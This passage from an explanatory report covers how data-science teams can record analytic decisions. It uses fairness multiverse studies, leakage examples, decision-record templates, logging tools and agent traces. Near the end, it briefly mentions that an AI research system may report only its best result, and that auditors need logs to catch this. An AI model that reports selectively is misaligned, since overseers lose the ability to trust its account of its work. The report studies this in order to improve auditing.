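Simson and colleagues applied this method to a model that predicts whether low-income Americans under 65 have public health insurance. The data came from a large census survey. They varied nine design choices, which gave 61,440 combinations. The last column of the table shows how much of the variation in fairness each choice explained on its own.

| Choice | Options | Share explained (percent) |
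|---|---|---|
| How to balance the split between training and test data | 4 | 37.5 |
| Where to set the cut-off for a positive prediction | 3 | 8.1 |
| Whether to leave out race, sex or both as inputs | 4 | 0.5 or less |
| Which racial groups to drop from the training data | 5 | 0.5 or less |
| Whether to put numerical variables on a common scale | 2 | 0.5 or less |
| Whether and how to group ages into bands | 4 | 0.5 or less |
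| Whether and how to group incomes into bands | 4 | 0.5 or less |
| How to turn ordered categories into numbers | 2 | 0.5 or less |
| Which algorithm to use | 4 | 0.5 or less |

Their fairness measure, the equalised odds difference, compares racial groups on recall and on the false positive rate, which is the share of people who should not be flagged but are. The score is the largest difference between any two groups on either rate, and it ranges from 0 (no difference) to 1 (the greatest possible difference). Smart Check's first version would have scored about 0.18, because its false positive rates were 26 and 44 percent.

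The fairness scores of the 61,440 models covered the full range from 0 to 1. Accuracy ranged from 42 to 72 percent and was only weakly correlated with fairness (0.19). If a team had kept its most accurate model, that model's fairness score would have depended largely on chance.

The biggest influence was how the data was split into one part for training the model and another for testing it, which many analysts would hardly think of as a decision. They can split the data at random or "stratify" it, so that both parts contain the same proportions of, say, insured people or racial groups. This choice, the cut-off and the combination of the two explained about 77 percent of the variation. A cut-off based on the top tenth of scores produced the least fair models when the split was stratified by insurance status, but the fairest on average under every other kind of split. A reviewer would therefore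 have learned very little from a note about the cut-off alone.

Part of this variation may be noise. The measure is the largest difference between any two of nine racial groups, and the smallest group made up about 0.01 percent of the training data. In a group that small, one or two people in the test data can move the rate from 0 to 100 percent. Simson and colleagues got very similar results when they repeated the analysis with five random seeds, but that doesn't rule out noise, because a measure this sensitive to tiny groups would probably vary widely within each repetition.

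The grid also contains options that few people would defend. Simson and colleagues themselves advise against dropping small racial groups, and some of the models were less accurate than a coin flip. The range from 0 to 1 is therefore best read as an outer limit. Most models, however, performed about equally well overall but differed greatly in fairness.

### One model with 28 scores

Simson and colleagues then changed only how they evaluated the finished models. They could compare all the racial groups separately, or compare white people with everyone else combined. They could also include or exclude small groups, and test on the full data or on one of six subsets, such as a single county. This made 2 × 2 × 7 = 28 ways of scoring each model.

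For 94.5 percent of the models, the highest and lowest scores were at least 0.9 apart. One model with a typical amount of variation scored 0.638 under the standard evaluation and 0, a perfect score, under another. Simson and colleagues call deliberately using the freedom to choose an evaluation "fairness hacking".

A team can affect a fairness score without meaning to, for example by testing on one county because it has good data nowhere else. COMPAS, a popular dataset in criminal justice research, covers only Broward County in Florida. A client who receives a fairness score of 0 needs to know which people the team compared and where they lived, but the model's code may not include either.

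### Equally accurate models, different people

Two equally accurate models can make different predictions for the same person, which researchers call model multiplicity. Simson and colleagues cite findings that drawing a different random sample of the data can change the predictions for individuals.

The error rates of two models limit how often they can disagree. When both answer yes or no, they disagree about a person only if exactly one of them is wrong. Two models that are each 90 percent accurate on 1,000 loan applicants make 100 mistakes each. The number of applicants they disagree about can range from zero, if they make the same mistakes, to 200, or a fifth of the applicants, if none of their mistakes overlap.

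The reported accuracy is 90 percent whichever model the team keeps, but the choice determines whether those 200 people get the loan. The team may have had a good reason for its choice, or it may have kept the model that finished training first. Nobody can tell which from the accuracy figures, because they are identical.

### When test data leaks into training

Data leakage occurs when information from the test data reaches the model during its development. The test is meant to measure how the model will perform on new cases, so leakage usually makes the reported result too good. Even doing two steps in the wrong order can cause it.

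A hypothetical dataset covers 100 past customers, half of whom cancelled a service, and contains 1,000 yes-or-no variables unrelated to cancelling. By chance, the variable that best matches the cancellations will agree with them for about 66 of the 100 customers. If an analyst picks that variable and then sets aside 30 of the customers as a test, it will match about 66 percent of them too, because it was chosen partly for fitting those 30. On new customers, it would be right half the time. If the analyst had set the 30 aside before choosing, the test would have correctly shown about 50 percent. Comments describing each of these two steps would be accurate whichever came first.

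Leakage of this kind is a mistake rather than a discretionary decision, but the boundary is not always clear. A churn model like David's at DeltaTribe is trained on monthly records going back two years, so the same client can appear 24 times. If the analyst splits the records at random, some clients will appear in both the training and test data. That may be acceptable if the company only wants predictions about existing clients, although records from later months could still reveal what happened earlier. The test results would be misleading if the company planned to use the model on new clients. A reviewer needs to know how the analyst split the data and what the company wanted the model for.

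### Do these results apply to company models?

None of these studies used a model that a company had in service, so applying their results to business takes some inference. Simson and colleagues come closest, because they used ordinary prediction methods on census data. The large many-analyst studies are less comparable because they estimated effects that nobody can check afterwards, whereas a company that predicts which clients will leave can later count those who did.

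This feedback should expose some bad choices, but it is incomplete. AutoServe rarely learned which applicants the dealers had approved, and Amsterdam learned the truth only about the applications it investigated. Even complete feedback would not show whether the team had chosen a sensible target or fairness measure.

Colleagues in one company share code and habits, so their results would probably differ less than those of strangers from different disciplines. This agreement doesn't make the results correct. If everyone deletes incomplete records, for example, comparing two colleagues' results will not show how the deletion affects them.

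Other differences suggest that company results could be less reliable than the research ones. Breznau and colleagues promised authorship to every team that finished, whatever it found. A data scientist may have a client waiting for a good number, and the AI experiment suggests that looking for one shifts results much more than expecting one. Companies also often have to assemble their data from several sources, whereas the research teams received theirs in a usable form. If cleaning matters as much as the economics study indicates, data scientists in companies have more opportunities to make choices that change the result before anyone picks an algorithm.

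But many choices will not matter. In the insurance example, seven of the nine choices explained almost nothing on their own. Bertran and colleagues gave AI analysts the written method of one of the original red-card teams and let them fill in whatever it left out. The new estimates clustered around the team's own, and the undocumented choices did not change the conclusion.

These choices are hard to predict. Few people would have guessed that how the data was split would affect fairness far more than removing race from the inputs, and Simson and colleagues warn against assuming that the same ranking holds elsewhere. A team can check its own model with fairly little computation. When the researchers analysed a random 1 percent of their grid, about 600 models, they identified the important choices almost as well as with the full grid, although the order of the minor ones was unreliable. The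 check covers only the choices a team lists, so if Max's team had taken the cut-off of 500 as given, a multiverse analysis would have kept it in every version.

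## What should the record contain?

Passi and Jackson list data decisions, model choices and interim results as things to document, but they don't suggest a format. Researchers and software developers have proposed several formats, which supply much of the missing detail.

### Data decisions

When a team excludes records, it should write down the rule, the number of records removed and whom they described, because the total can hide a much larger loss in one group. Suppose that 800 of 1,000 applicants are employees and 200 are self-employed, and that income is missing for 16 of the employees and 60 of the self-employed. Deleting the incomplete records removes 7.6 percent of all applicants but 30 percent of the self-employed.

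The team should also note whether it kept the original data, because nobody can try a different rule later without that data. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) includes this question in the datasheet, its proposed questionnaire for dataset creators.

The record should state why values are missing as well as how they were handled. An income may be missing because the applicant has none, the applicant refused to state it, or a supplier never collected it. Filling the gap with the average income would be a bad mistake in the first case and may be tolerable in the last. The datasheet includes a question about why information is missing, but that question excludes deliberately removed information. Such removals come under a later question on preprocessing, which calls for a description but not a reason.

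When a team merges data from several sources, it has to decide how to match the records, what to do with those that have no match and which source to use when two conflict. Counts before and after the merge show how many records were lost. If only 8,500 of 10,000 customers appear in a file of card payments, dropping the other 1,500 may remove everyone who pays only in cash.

A proxy is a measurable stand-in for something harder to measure. In *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021) recommend recording which proxies a team selected and why, and give the example of using a student's grade point average to represent success. Recording where the proxy is likely to fail also helps. At AutoServe, a credit score above 500 stood in for getting a loan, so a prediction that someone with a score of 520 would get a loan would count as correct even if every dealer turned them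 down.

Labels are the answers a model learns from, and the people who assign them often disagree. *Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) gives an invented example in which annotators split two to one over a product in a dataset, and a reviewer accepts the label "medical device". The record keeps the dissenting vote and identifies the written policy that settled the matter. It also includes a warning that the label does not show that the product is legally a medical device, which a later user might otherwise assume.

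### Model choices

Cobbe and colleagues suggest recording the approaches a team tried, including those it discarded, and how it tuned them. The amount of tuning is worth recording too, because a model that somebody adjusted for two weeks will often beat one that ran once with default settings, and a reader who sees only the two scores will probably attribute the difference to the algorithm.

The entry for a metric needs its formula, the data it was applied to and the reason for preferring it, because a name alone can mislead, as when DeepNetwork used "accuracy" for precision. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues (2018), in *Model Cards for Model Reporting*, already ask for such reasons in the model card, a one- or two-page summary that accompanies a released model. The stricter instructions in *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (2026) tell developers to justify why their metrics are more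 suitable than others.

Entries about fairness need particular care because the word covers conflicting measures. Cobbe and colleagues describe a dispute over a US model that predicted reoffending. Among defendants who did not reoffend, the model rated Black people as medium or high risk more than twice as often as white people. Its developers replied that defendants with the same score reoffended at about the same rate, whatever their race. An entry that reads "checked for fairness" could refer to either measure.

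The most useful details to record about a threshold are where it came from and how many people fall just on the wrong side of it. For instance, a threshold based on the number of available investigators may need to change whenever that number does.

The record should also state why the team stopped tuning the model, although the model card has no prompt for this. A team may stop because it has run out of time, because further tuning no longer helps, or because the latest performance figure will please the client. In the last case, the figure is probably too high, since the team may have stopped on a lucky result.

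### Interim results

Every additional comparison gives luck another chance. Suppose that a team tests 20 models on the same 200 cases, and that each model would be right 60 percent of the time in the long run. Chance alone spreads their scores around 60 percent with a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 200) ≈ 0.035,

or 3.5 percentage points. If the models' mistakes are unrelated, the best of 20 scores will on average be about 1.87 standard deviations above the mean. The winner will therefore score between 66 and 67 percent without being any better than the others. With only five models, the winner would score about 64 percent. Real candidates tend to make similar mistakes, which reduces the effect, but a reader who doesn't know the number of comparisons cannot allow for it at all.

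For each failed trial, a line or two is usually enough to record what the team tried, which data they used, what resulted and why they stopped. *Atlas* (2026), a paper on making sense of long runs by AI agents, distinguishes directions that an agent pursued, rejected and deferred. The distinction is just as useful for human work, because an idea put off for lack of data has not failed.

Tests that a team did not run can matter as much as those it did. *Towards Accountability for Machine Learning Datasets* (Hutchinson, Smart and colleagues, 2021) provides a template for reporting tests of a dataset, including a table of untested requirements and the reason each was left untested. A similar table for Smart Check might have explained why the city did not check for bias against applicants with children.

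The record should also include what managers and clients saw. At DeltaTribe, two business analysts called the churn results "useful" within minutes of seeing them and agreed to a pilot test. According to Passi and Jackson, performance metrics came up once in the hour-long meeting, and nobody inspected individual customer accounts. The analysts relied only on a list of the features the models weighted most heavily. Someone who later found only the models' scores would assume that the analysts had accepted a precision of 30 percent. A copy of the slides, with the date and the names of those present, would prevent this misunderstanding.

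### The fields of a decision record

Software developers have a short form for recording decisions, the architecture decision record, which Michael Nygard described in Cognitect's *Documenting Architecture Decisions* (2011). It is a numbered text file of one or two pages, with a title and sections for the context, decision, status and consequences. Nygard wanted to spare newcomers from having to accept or reverse old decisions blindly. If a team reverses a decision, it keeps the old record and marks it as superseded.

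*Architecture Decision Record*, a later article on the programmer Martin Fowler's website, suggests that short decision records are worth considering outside software architecture. Data work needs a few more fields than Nygard's format provides:

1. The question, phrased so that more than one answer is possible.
2. The options, including doing nothing.
3. The choice, described precisely enough for someone else to repeat it.
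4. The reason this option seemed better than the others.
5. The evidence available at the time, including assumptions. Anything the team learns later goes into a new entry.
6. The effect on the results and on groups of people, with "unknown" where nobody has checked.
7. The people who decided, those they consulted and those who disagreed, with their grounds.
8. Links to the exact versions of the code and the data.
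9. The events or findings that would reopen the matter.

Brandes suggests testing whether a field is necessary by leaving it blank and checking whether a reader can still explain the decision, tell how far to rely on it, repeat it and challenge it. Without the data version, for example, nobody can repeat a deletion, and without the last field a reader cannot tell when the decision has gone out of date.

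Brandes's own list of ten questions includes two that are easy to overlook: what the decision does not establish, and where someone can object to it. In the list above, the first belongs with the effect on results and the second with the people.

Teams will probably leave the field for disagreement empty more often than any other. "No objections" may mean that five colleagues agreed or that nobody asked them, so the entry should name the people who had a chance to object.

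### What existing formats leave out

*A comprehensive review of techniques for documenting artificial intelligence* (Königstorfer, 2024) examined 38 papers and found that the available guidelines tend to cover one area, such as training data or model development. A team may have to combine several guidelines to meet even a single requirement. No auditor or governance expert had evaluated any of the guidelines.

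Koenigstorfer, Krieger and Thalmann (2024) tried to fill this gap in *Bridging AI Development and Compliance* by designing a guideline for documenting AI applications. They evaluated it in two use cases with seven practitioners and had an AI auditor validate it. They also derived four design principles: adapt the documentation to its context, reuse existing evidence, make the documentation process clear, and link the documentation to evidence from the system itself. Newer templates, such as *TechOps* (2025), follow the EU's AI Act.

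The table compares the main proposals by how much they help with recording decisions.

| Source | What it describes | Most useful content | Main gaps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitect: architecture decision record | One decision | Context, status, and good and bad consequences | No separate fields for rejected options, disagreement or the people affected |
| Gebru and colleagues: datasheet | One dataset | Reasons for missing data, reasons for recommended data splits, whether the original data survives | Rejected ways of cleaning the data, disagreement, model choices |
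| Mitchell and colleagues: model card | One released model | Metrics, thresholds, results by group, unsuitable uses | Rejected models, number of trials, disagreement |
| Hutchinson and colleagues: dataset design template | The plan for one dataset | Existing datasets and why they are unsuitable, acceptable correlations, known caveats | Model choices, effect of each decision on the results |
| Cobbe and colleagues: stage-by-stage records | A whole automated decision process, in 12 steps from procurement to disclosure | Dismissed options, proxies, discarded approaches, managers' approvals | A format for the individual entry |
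| Koenigstorfer and colleagues: design principles | The way an organisation documents AI | Reuse of evidence, links to the system | The principles do not specify fields |

Datasheets and model cards describe finished products, so they have little room for the alternatives that were considered. Gebru and colleagues state that datasheets are not intended for tracing where data came from or tracking its versions. Their questions are still good prompts. For example, *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) lists one about whether a dataset's composition or processing could affect its future uses, which would have brought up the deleted leads at AutoServe.

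Hutchinson and colleagues come closer to recording decisions as people make them. They propose five documents for each dataset: a requirements specification, a design document, an implementation diary, a testing report and a maintenance plan. The design document should cover trade-offs and the alternatives considered, and the diary should explain why people did things as they did. The requirements template has a signature grid, a change log and a question about how the team resolved conflicting needs. Anyone filling in the design template should also consider which questions they would dread from a reviewer.

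Cobbe and colleagues give the broadest account but deliberately do not specify a format. A team could use their 12 steps as a checklist of where decisions arise, and record each important decision using the nine fields above.

### A complete record: the deleted loan leads

The following entry shows what Max could have written when he deleted the leads near the cut-off. Details in italics are invented, and the rest comes from the published accounts of the project.

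| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Title and date | Deletion of leads in the 476–525 credit score range, *20 June 2017* |
| Question | How should we treat leads whose score range includes 500, when the model has to sort leads into those above and below 500? |
| Options | *(a) Count them all as below 500. (b) Count them all as above 500. (c) Assign them to either side at random.* (d) Delete them. |
| Choice | (d). We deleted every lead marked 476–525. Leads from suppliers that use other ranges stay in, even if their scores are close to 500. |
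| Reason | We can't tell which side of 500 these people are on, and everything else we tried made the model less accurate. |
| Evidence then available | Precision was 76 percent with (d) *and between 63 and 68 percent with the other options*. The cut-off of 500 comes from the business analysts, who based it on market analysis and some word of mouth. *We have not checked it against actual loans.* |
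| Effect on results | The 76 percent applies only to leads outside the deleted range. Precision inside it is unknown. We have score ranges for only about 100,000 of roughly 1,000,000 leads. |
| Effect on people | *We deleted 22,000 leads. Self-employed people make up 12 percent of all leads with a score range but 19 percent of those deleted.* The model may serve people near the cut-off badly. |
| People | Max decided. *He consulted two business analysts. One objected that dealers most need help with people just above 500. Nobody asked the dealers. Objections go to the project manager.* |
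| Code and data | *Code version 4f2a91c, lead file of 12 June. The deleted leads are in a separate file.* |
| Reopen if | *We obtain exact scores or narrower ranges, more than a tenth of new leads fall in this range, or loan records show that approvals do not rise sharply at 500.* |

The entry fits on a page. AutoServe's staff could have used it to ask why the model left out some of the people they most wanted to find. They might still have rejected the model, but for a better reason than disliking the numbers.

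A record can include every required section and still be useless. Brandes tested an existing format for decision records. Its software checks that every required section is present, but it accepted a record in which the claim, the rule and the limits of the decision were all blank. Stricter software can reject blanks, but it would still accept a stock phrase in place of a specific answer.

Stock phrases are common in practice. Brandes also examined 25 published statements in which online platforms gave reasons for restricting content or accounts. In 18 of them, or 24 on a stricter reading, no free text explained why the item fell under the rule the platform applied. A language model coded the statements and Brandes checked the coding, so the exact count is debatable.

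An entry can also be specific and untrue. If Max had deleted the leads first and made up the comparison afterwards, the table would look the same. Brandes points out that checking the record alone cannot expose this. A colleague could expose it by running all four options on the saved data, if the links to the code and data still worked.

### A short log of interim results

Comparisons between models need less space. The log below shows how DeltaTribe's churn project might have recorded its trials. It assumes 2,700 clients, 500 of whom later left, based on the chief technology officer's description of what he wanted. The precision of the first two trials and the overwriting of the daily data come from Passi and Jackson's study, and everything else is invented.

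| Trial | Clients flagged | Leavers among them | Precision (percent) | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Monthly subscription data | 1,000 | 200 | 20 | Rejected: less precise than trial 2 |
| 2. Daily activity data | 600 | 180 | 30 | Chosen |
| 3. Both kinds of data | 580 | 180 | 31 | Rejected: avoiding 20 false alarms did not justify the extra work |
| 4. Daily activity data, lower threshold | 1,400 | 350 | 25 | Rejected: too many false alarms |
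| 5. Six months of activity data | – | – | – | Deferred: the company overwrites this data every day |

*Shown to DeltaTribe on 9 June: trial 2 only. Reason for stopping: the date of the meeting.*

The log makes it possible to question the choice. Trial 2 flagged only 36 percent of the clients who left, compared with 70 percent for trial 4. But of the 2,200 clients who stayed, trial 2 correctly left 81 percent unflagged, compared with 52 percent for trial 4. That suited the data scientists, who were tuning for specificity. The chief technology officer put sensitivity first and would probably have preferred trial 4, but he could not have asked for it without knowing it existed.

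A full decision record for this choice would refer to the trials by number instead of repeating their results. It would also state that the team compared four models on the same clients, so that readers could take into account that the best result may be partly due to chance.

### Which choices deserve an entry?

A project involves far too many small choices for each to get a page of its own. Two questions pick out the ones that deserve it:

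1. Could a competent colleague reasonably have chosen otherwise?
2. Would the other choice have changed the result or the people affected?

A choice needs an entry if the answer to both questions is yes. If nobody knows the answer to the second, the team can rerun the analysis with the other option. If that is impractical, it is safer to write the entry.

The decision about correcting the records of more than 50,000 loan applicants with high incomes should clearly be documented, because Max and two senior colleagues disagreed about it. If those applicants were among the full set of about 1,000,000 leads, the decision affected roughly one lead in 20.

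Data scientists can also choose whether to record income in dollars or in thousands of dollars, but for some models the choice makes no difference. A decision tree, which sorts people by a series of yes-or-no questions, separates applicants the same way whether the cutoff is 5,000 dollars or 5 thousand dollars. With such a model, a code comment that gives the unit is enough.

The effect of the split between training and test data is harder to judge. With monthly records like those behind David's churn model, a colleague might keep all of a client's records on the same side instead of dividing them at random, so the team should try both. A comment is enough if precision is 20 percent one way and 19 percent the other, but if it drops from 20 to 12 percent, the team needs to write an entry for the choice and tell the client.

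Legal requirements fail the first question, although a team should still keep proof that it complied with them. Because the rule is applied to one choice at a time, it can miss two choices that matter only in combination. A team that has run a multiverse analysis should use those results instead.

### Doesn't recording everything bury what matters?

Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that recording everything can require vast amounts of storage and leave reviewers with more material than they can use. They cite earlier research on "inadvertent opacity", in which an organisation makes its work harder to understand by providing too much information or presenting it badly. Organisations can also do this on purpose. Detailed records carry a privacy risk as well, but a reviewer can usually learn as much from a count of deleted leads by type of employment as from a list of names.

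They propose choosing information by four criteria. It should be relevant to the forum, accurate, proportionate to the detail the forum needs, and comprehensible to its readers. AutoServe's project manager mainly needed to be told, in one sentence, that the 76 percent did not apply to people with scores near 500. An auditor would want the whole entry, and a programmer taking over the model would want the link to the code.

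The little evidence on readers' preferences supports being selective. In *ClearFairy* (2025), a study of a tool that captures designers' decisions, five participants said that when working with others they would rather see summaries, or key decisions that differed from their own approach, than raw details. They were designers, not data scientists or auditors, and an auditor may well need the details. There is also a limit to how much people can write. *AssumptionMiner* (2026), which describes a tool for extracting the assumptions in AI-generated code, notes that routine decisions are too numerous for people to write up by hand as architecture decision records.

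When only some decisions are recorded, whoever selects them can leave out the embarrassing ones. The best protection is to log every trial, even if only some decisions get a full record. Each trial takes only one line, and leaving out the failures would hide how many comparisons the team made. An auditor can then ask about any promising trial that the team dropped without recording why.

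## How can the record be made during the work, by people or by AI agents?

Software can fill in several fields of a decision record, such as the date, the code version and the results of each trial. A person has to give the reason for the decision, which is easiest to do on the day it is made.

### From a discussion to an approved entry

*Callisto* (Wang, Wu and colleagues, 2020) gives an example of how such decisions often begin. Two data scientists, Alice and Bob, want to predict house prices. Alice asks about two outliers on a chart of price against living area. Bob finds that both sales were in 2008, and Alice wonders whether the financial crash explains them.

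The illustration ends there. In an invented continuation, the team could turn the conversation into a decision record like this:

1. Bob opens an entry as soon as he sees that there is more than one reasonable answer. He lists three options: keep the two houses, delete them, or give the model the year of sale as a feature.
2. He tries all three and adds the results, including those of the options he drops.
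3. He writes down the choice and the reason the same day. Alice disagrees and adds her objection in her own words.
4. Bob saves the entry in the same Git commit as the change to the code, along with a fingerprint of the data file.
5. A colleague who took no part in the discussion reruns the chosen option from the links and checks whether the reason fits the results.
6. The project manager approves the entry or sends it back. After approval nobody edits it, and any change of mind goes into a new entry.

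Bob writes the entry because he did the work and knows what he dropped. Someone other than Alice or Bob should review it, since both may take the crash for granted. For a decision with little effect outside the team, the reviewer could approve the entry without involving the manager.

The fingerprint is a hash, a short string that a program computes from the contents of a file. Changing one character in the file produces a different hash, so a later reader can check that they have the same data as Bob. Git also identifies commits by hashes, but it takes their dates from the writer's own computer, and the writer can change its clock.

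Chen, Liu and Fayek (2026), in *Fine-Grained Traceability for Transparent ML Pipelines*, describe a stronger safeguard called FG-Trac. The system hashes every entry in a log, combines the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats this until one hash remains. It publishes this final hash on a blockchain, a public ledger that nobody can secretly rewrite. If someone later alters an entry, recomputing the final hash gives a different result from the published one. Checking an entry takes only one extra hash for each round of pairing, or about 20 for a log of 1,000,000 entries, because each round halves the number of hashes.

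A team with a short decision log could get much the same protection by emailing the latest hash to its client or auditor every week. In either case, the hash proves only that nobody has changed the entry since then, not that the entry was true.

*Ethic Amanuensis* (Murray-Rust and Tsiakas, 2023) proposes starting the record before anyone writes code. The people commissioning a system and the people building it agree on a list of concerns, such as whether the training data contains enough examples from each group. Programmers then add structured comments to their code, and a program warns them about any concern the comments do not address.

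In their example, a team predicts which students will drop out. It rebalances the data by gender and socioeconomic status, and checks the model for fairness by gender and age. Two warnings remain, one about fairness by socioeconomic status and one about balance by nationality, and the program saves them with the model. This helps because people easily forget to record what they haven't done. But the simplest checks look only for a comment saying the model is fair, so an untrue comment would remove the warning.

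### What software records automatically

Three kinds of tools can record data work with little effort from the analyst. An experiment tracker, such as MLflow or Weights & Biases, saves the settings and results of training runs. Data versioning software keeps earlier versions of the data. A provenance graph shows which files, steps and people a result came from. The table applies them to the loan leads that Max deleted at AutoServe.

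| Tool | What it could have recorded | What a person would have had to add |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment tracker | The date, settings and precision of each attempt | Why Max tried these options and why he stopped |
| Data versioning | The list of leads before and after the deletion | That the deleted leads were inconvenient rather than wrong |
| Provenance graph | That the shorter list came from the longer one, through a script that Max ran | That the cut-off of 500 came from the business analysts and rested partly on word of mouth |

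*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes PROV-DM, from the web standards body W3C, as the most mature standard vocabulary for provenance graphs. PROV-DM describes entities (such as files), activities (such as running a script) and agents (people or software), and connects them with relations such as "used", "was derived from" and "acted on behalf of". None of these relations expresses that someone preferred one option to another.

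Programmers can also write their own log messages, which could include reasons. *Logging Requirement for Continuous Auditing of Responsible Machine Learning-based Applications* (Foalem, Da Silva and colleagues, 2025) examined 85 machine learning projects on GitHub that showed some concern for privacy, fairness or similar principles.

 They extracted 2,937 logging statements, which are lines of code that save a message or a number while a program runs, and sorted a sample of 340 by content:

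| What the statement recorded | Share of sample (percent) |
|---|---|
| General information, such as debugging messages | 73.2 |
| Model settings | 14.1 |
| Performance, such as accuracy or recall | 5.0 |
| Model weights (the values learned in training) | 4.4 |
| Unclear | 3.2 |

Foalem and colleagues conclude that practitioners "predominantly log only business metrics", meaning measures such as accuracy and recall. Those measures made up only 5 percent of the sample, but the survey fits the conclusion better. Of 22 practitioners, 20 said they considered, documented or logged such measures, and none said so of individual fairness (whether a model treats similar people alike). However, only 0.8 percent of the people invited took part.

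The sample is also weak evidence about experiment trackers, because 250 of the 340 statements came from Python's general-purpose logging tool. The researchers were looking for metrics, so they would have counted a message that gave a reason as general information. The study therefore cannot show how often people log reasons, although debugging messages seem unlikely to contain many.

### Tools that prompt people for reasons

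Bhat, Coursey and colleagues (2023), in *Aspirations and Practice of ML Model Documentation*, tested whether a tool could get data scientists to write better model cards. Their tool, DocML, shows the model card in a panel beside the notebook. It explains what belongs in each section, links to good examples and points out empty sections before the user exports the card. It also links sections of the card to the code they describe.

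Sixteen people took part, eight with DocML and eight without. All learned about model cards beforehand. They received a notebook with an incomplete model card. They first chose between two models and completed the card, then built a new model and updated the card. Each task took about 20 minutes.

Three people with DocML wrote about ethics, for instance by noting that the model used race, and nobody in the other group did. This is encouraging but could easily be luck. If three of the 16 would have written about ethics anyway, the chance that all three would land in the DocML group is

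(8 × 7 × 6) / (16 × 15 × 14) = 0.1,

or one in ten. DocML did not help people find mistakes. The researchers had planted three inconsistencies in the card, and the eight people with DocML fixed nine in total, compared with ten in the other group. The tool did make it easier to find the relevant code and to keep the card consistent with the notebook. Bhat and colleagues could not test whether people would keep responding to the prompts after months of use. The prompts also follow the model card, so they don't ask about rejected options.

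Callisto instead saves the conversations people have anyway. Wang and colleagues first studied 760 chat messages from three pairs of students working on a shared notebook. Of the 359 messages about ideas for the analysis, 101 (28 percent) were about ideas that the pair never tried or that had disappeared from the final notebook. But about a third of all messages were useless for explaining the work, and many of the rest made sense only to someone who knew which part of the notebook they were about.

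Callisto puts chat inside the notebook and automatically links each message to the cell its writer is working on. A reader can click on a cell to see the messages about it, or on a message to see the notebook as it was at the time. Users can also create links themselves, but in the first test they did so for only 7 percent of messages, even though it took two clicks. The automatic links were right 92 percent of the time.

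In the main test, 20 people took over an unfinished project and answered questions about what their predecessors had done. Ten used Callisto, and ten had the same chat and notebook without the links. Two experts marked the answers out of 50. The average score was 30.05 with the links and 23.75 without, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.014). The two groups took about the same time. One question was about outliers. The predecessors had tested two explanations for them and overwritten the code for the first. People with Callisto found both explanations, while most of the others reported only the second.

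One participant said, "with the chat messages, I can know what they were thinking". Both groups had the messages, so the experiment shows the benefit of the links rather than of the chat. People with the links still scored only 60 percent, so some of the history remained hard to follow.

The original Callisto paper reports a test with 32 people, all but one of them students, who worked on a single problem in a laboratory. The survey by Zhang and colleagues instead describes them as 33 practitioners. At a company like AutoServe, staff might discuss a cut-off in a meeting or a phone call, which Callisto would not capture.

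Later projects have extended the idea. *EDBooks* (2024) links dialogue to code to teach programming, and *From Computational to Conversational Notebooks* (2024) discusses placing conversations with an AI assistant next to the code they concern. Keeping those conversations would save the requests that led to a change as well as the change itself.

### Rebuilding the record afterwards

A team that kept no log may still have its code and final report, and *ForkSCOPE* (Balaji, Yeltekin and Zheng, 2026) uses language models to recover decisions from them. It first separates the lines of code that carry out decisions from routine ones, such as those that load a file. It then splits the report into claims and matches them with the decisions. A decision that matches no claim is a "silent decision".

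To compare many analyses, ForkSCOPE also groups decisions that are alternative answers to the same question. Two decisions belong to separate questions if a competent analyst could make both in one script, such as deleting incomplete records and taking the logarithm of incomes. Deleting a record and filling in its missing values belong to the same question, because an analyst can't do both to one record.

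Balaji and colleagues applied ForkSCOPE to 204 of the AI analyses by Bertran and colleagues and 19 by the original human teams, all on the question about red cards and skin colour. They found 3,946 decisions, or about 18 per analysis. The written reports alone revealed about 64 percent of the decisions in the AI analyses and 53 percent in the human ones. Yet only 7 to 9 percent of decisions were silent.

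This gap probably arises because vague sentences count in one measure but not the other. Readers can match "we cleaned the data" to a particular deletion only if they can see the code. The share of silent decisions is also uncertain, because it roughly doubled when the researchers switched to another language model, and they don't know which model was closer to the truth. The comparison between people and AI is weak too, since only 19 of the 31 human teams in the collection supplied a script.

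The whole exercise cost $804 in model use, or about $3.60 per analysis, so a company could afford to rebuild a neglected log. But ForkSCOPE can only copy reasons that the report gives.

A log rebuilt afterwards should show its gaps. *AI-Driven Reproducibility and Analytical Robustness in Scientific Discovery* (2026) instructs a language model to distinguish between choices stated in a report, settings visible in the run log, choices the analyst must have made but did not specify, and decisions that remain unknown. Any evidence must be quoted word for word. A team could use the same four labels and note when the log was rebuilt, so that nobody mistakes it for a record made at the time.

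### When an AI agent does the analysis

An AI agent can carry out a whole analysis from a short request, making choices that its user never sees. In *Vibe Visualizing* (2026), two participants used ChatGPT to chart the budgets and earnings of films over time. The charts had almost identical designs but showed opposite trends, because one used the average for each year and the other used the total. Participants were often unaware that ChatGPT had made such decisions for them.

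Someone who works alongside an agent may remember what happened. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) points out that when an agent runs unsupervised, the only record of its reasoning is what the software captures. The team should therefore save the exact prompts, the model version and the agent's trace, which consists of its actions and intermediate results.

Traces of the work, such as logs and code, help reviewers considerably. *The More You Automate, the Less You See* (2025) tested how well automated auditors could spot four kinds of flaws in research by AI systems. The auditors did little better than chance when they had only the finished paper, but were significantly more accurate for all four flaws when they also had the logs and code. The full list of trials can show, for example, that a system reported only its best result.

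However, a trace can be too long to read, and its parts are often disconnected. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026) finds that existing tools record prompts, responses and actions, but few formats link all of these to the claims in the final answer. In *PROV-AGENT*, Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues (2025) extend the W3C vocabulary to connect an agent's prompts and decisions with later results. *LEDGER* (2026) lets a reviewer follow a finding about air quality back through a plot and tables to the source data.

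Even a well-organised reasoning trace is not a decision log. According to *Decision-Centric Research* (2026), someone who wants to judge a choice buried in a trace must first identify the alternatives and the criterion for choosing between them. This is the same work as filling in a decision record, and it is easier if the agent has to list its options before it acts.

Reviewers should also compare an agent's explanation with its code. In *When Do LLMs Model the Right Target?*, Zhang and Coston (2026) asked language models to write code for predicting risk in child welfare, healthcare and employment. In child welfare, the aim was to predict what would happen to a child if the authorities did not intervene. Past records are misleading because some children were safe only thanks to the help they received. One remedy is to train the risk model only on cases where nobody intervened, provided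 that the data include everything that influenced both the decision to intervene and the outcome.

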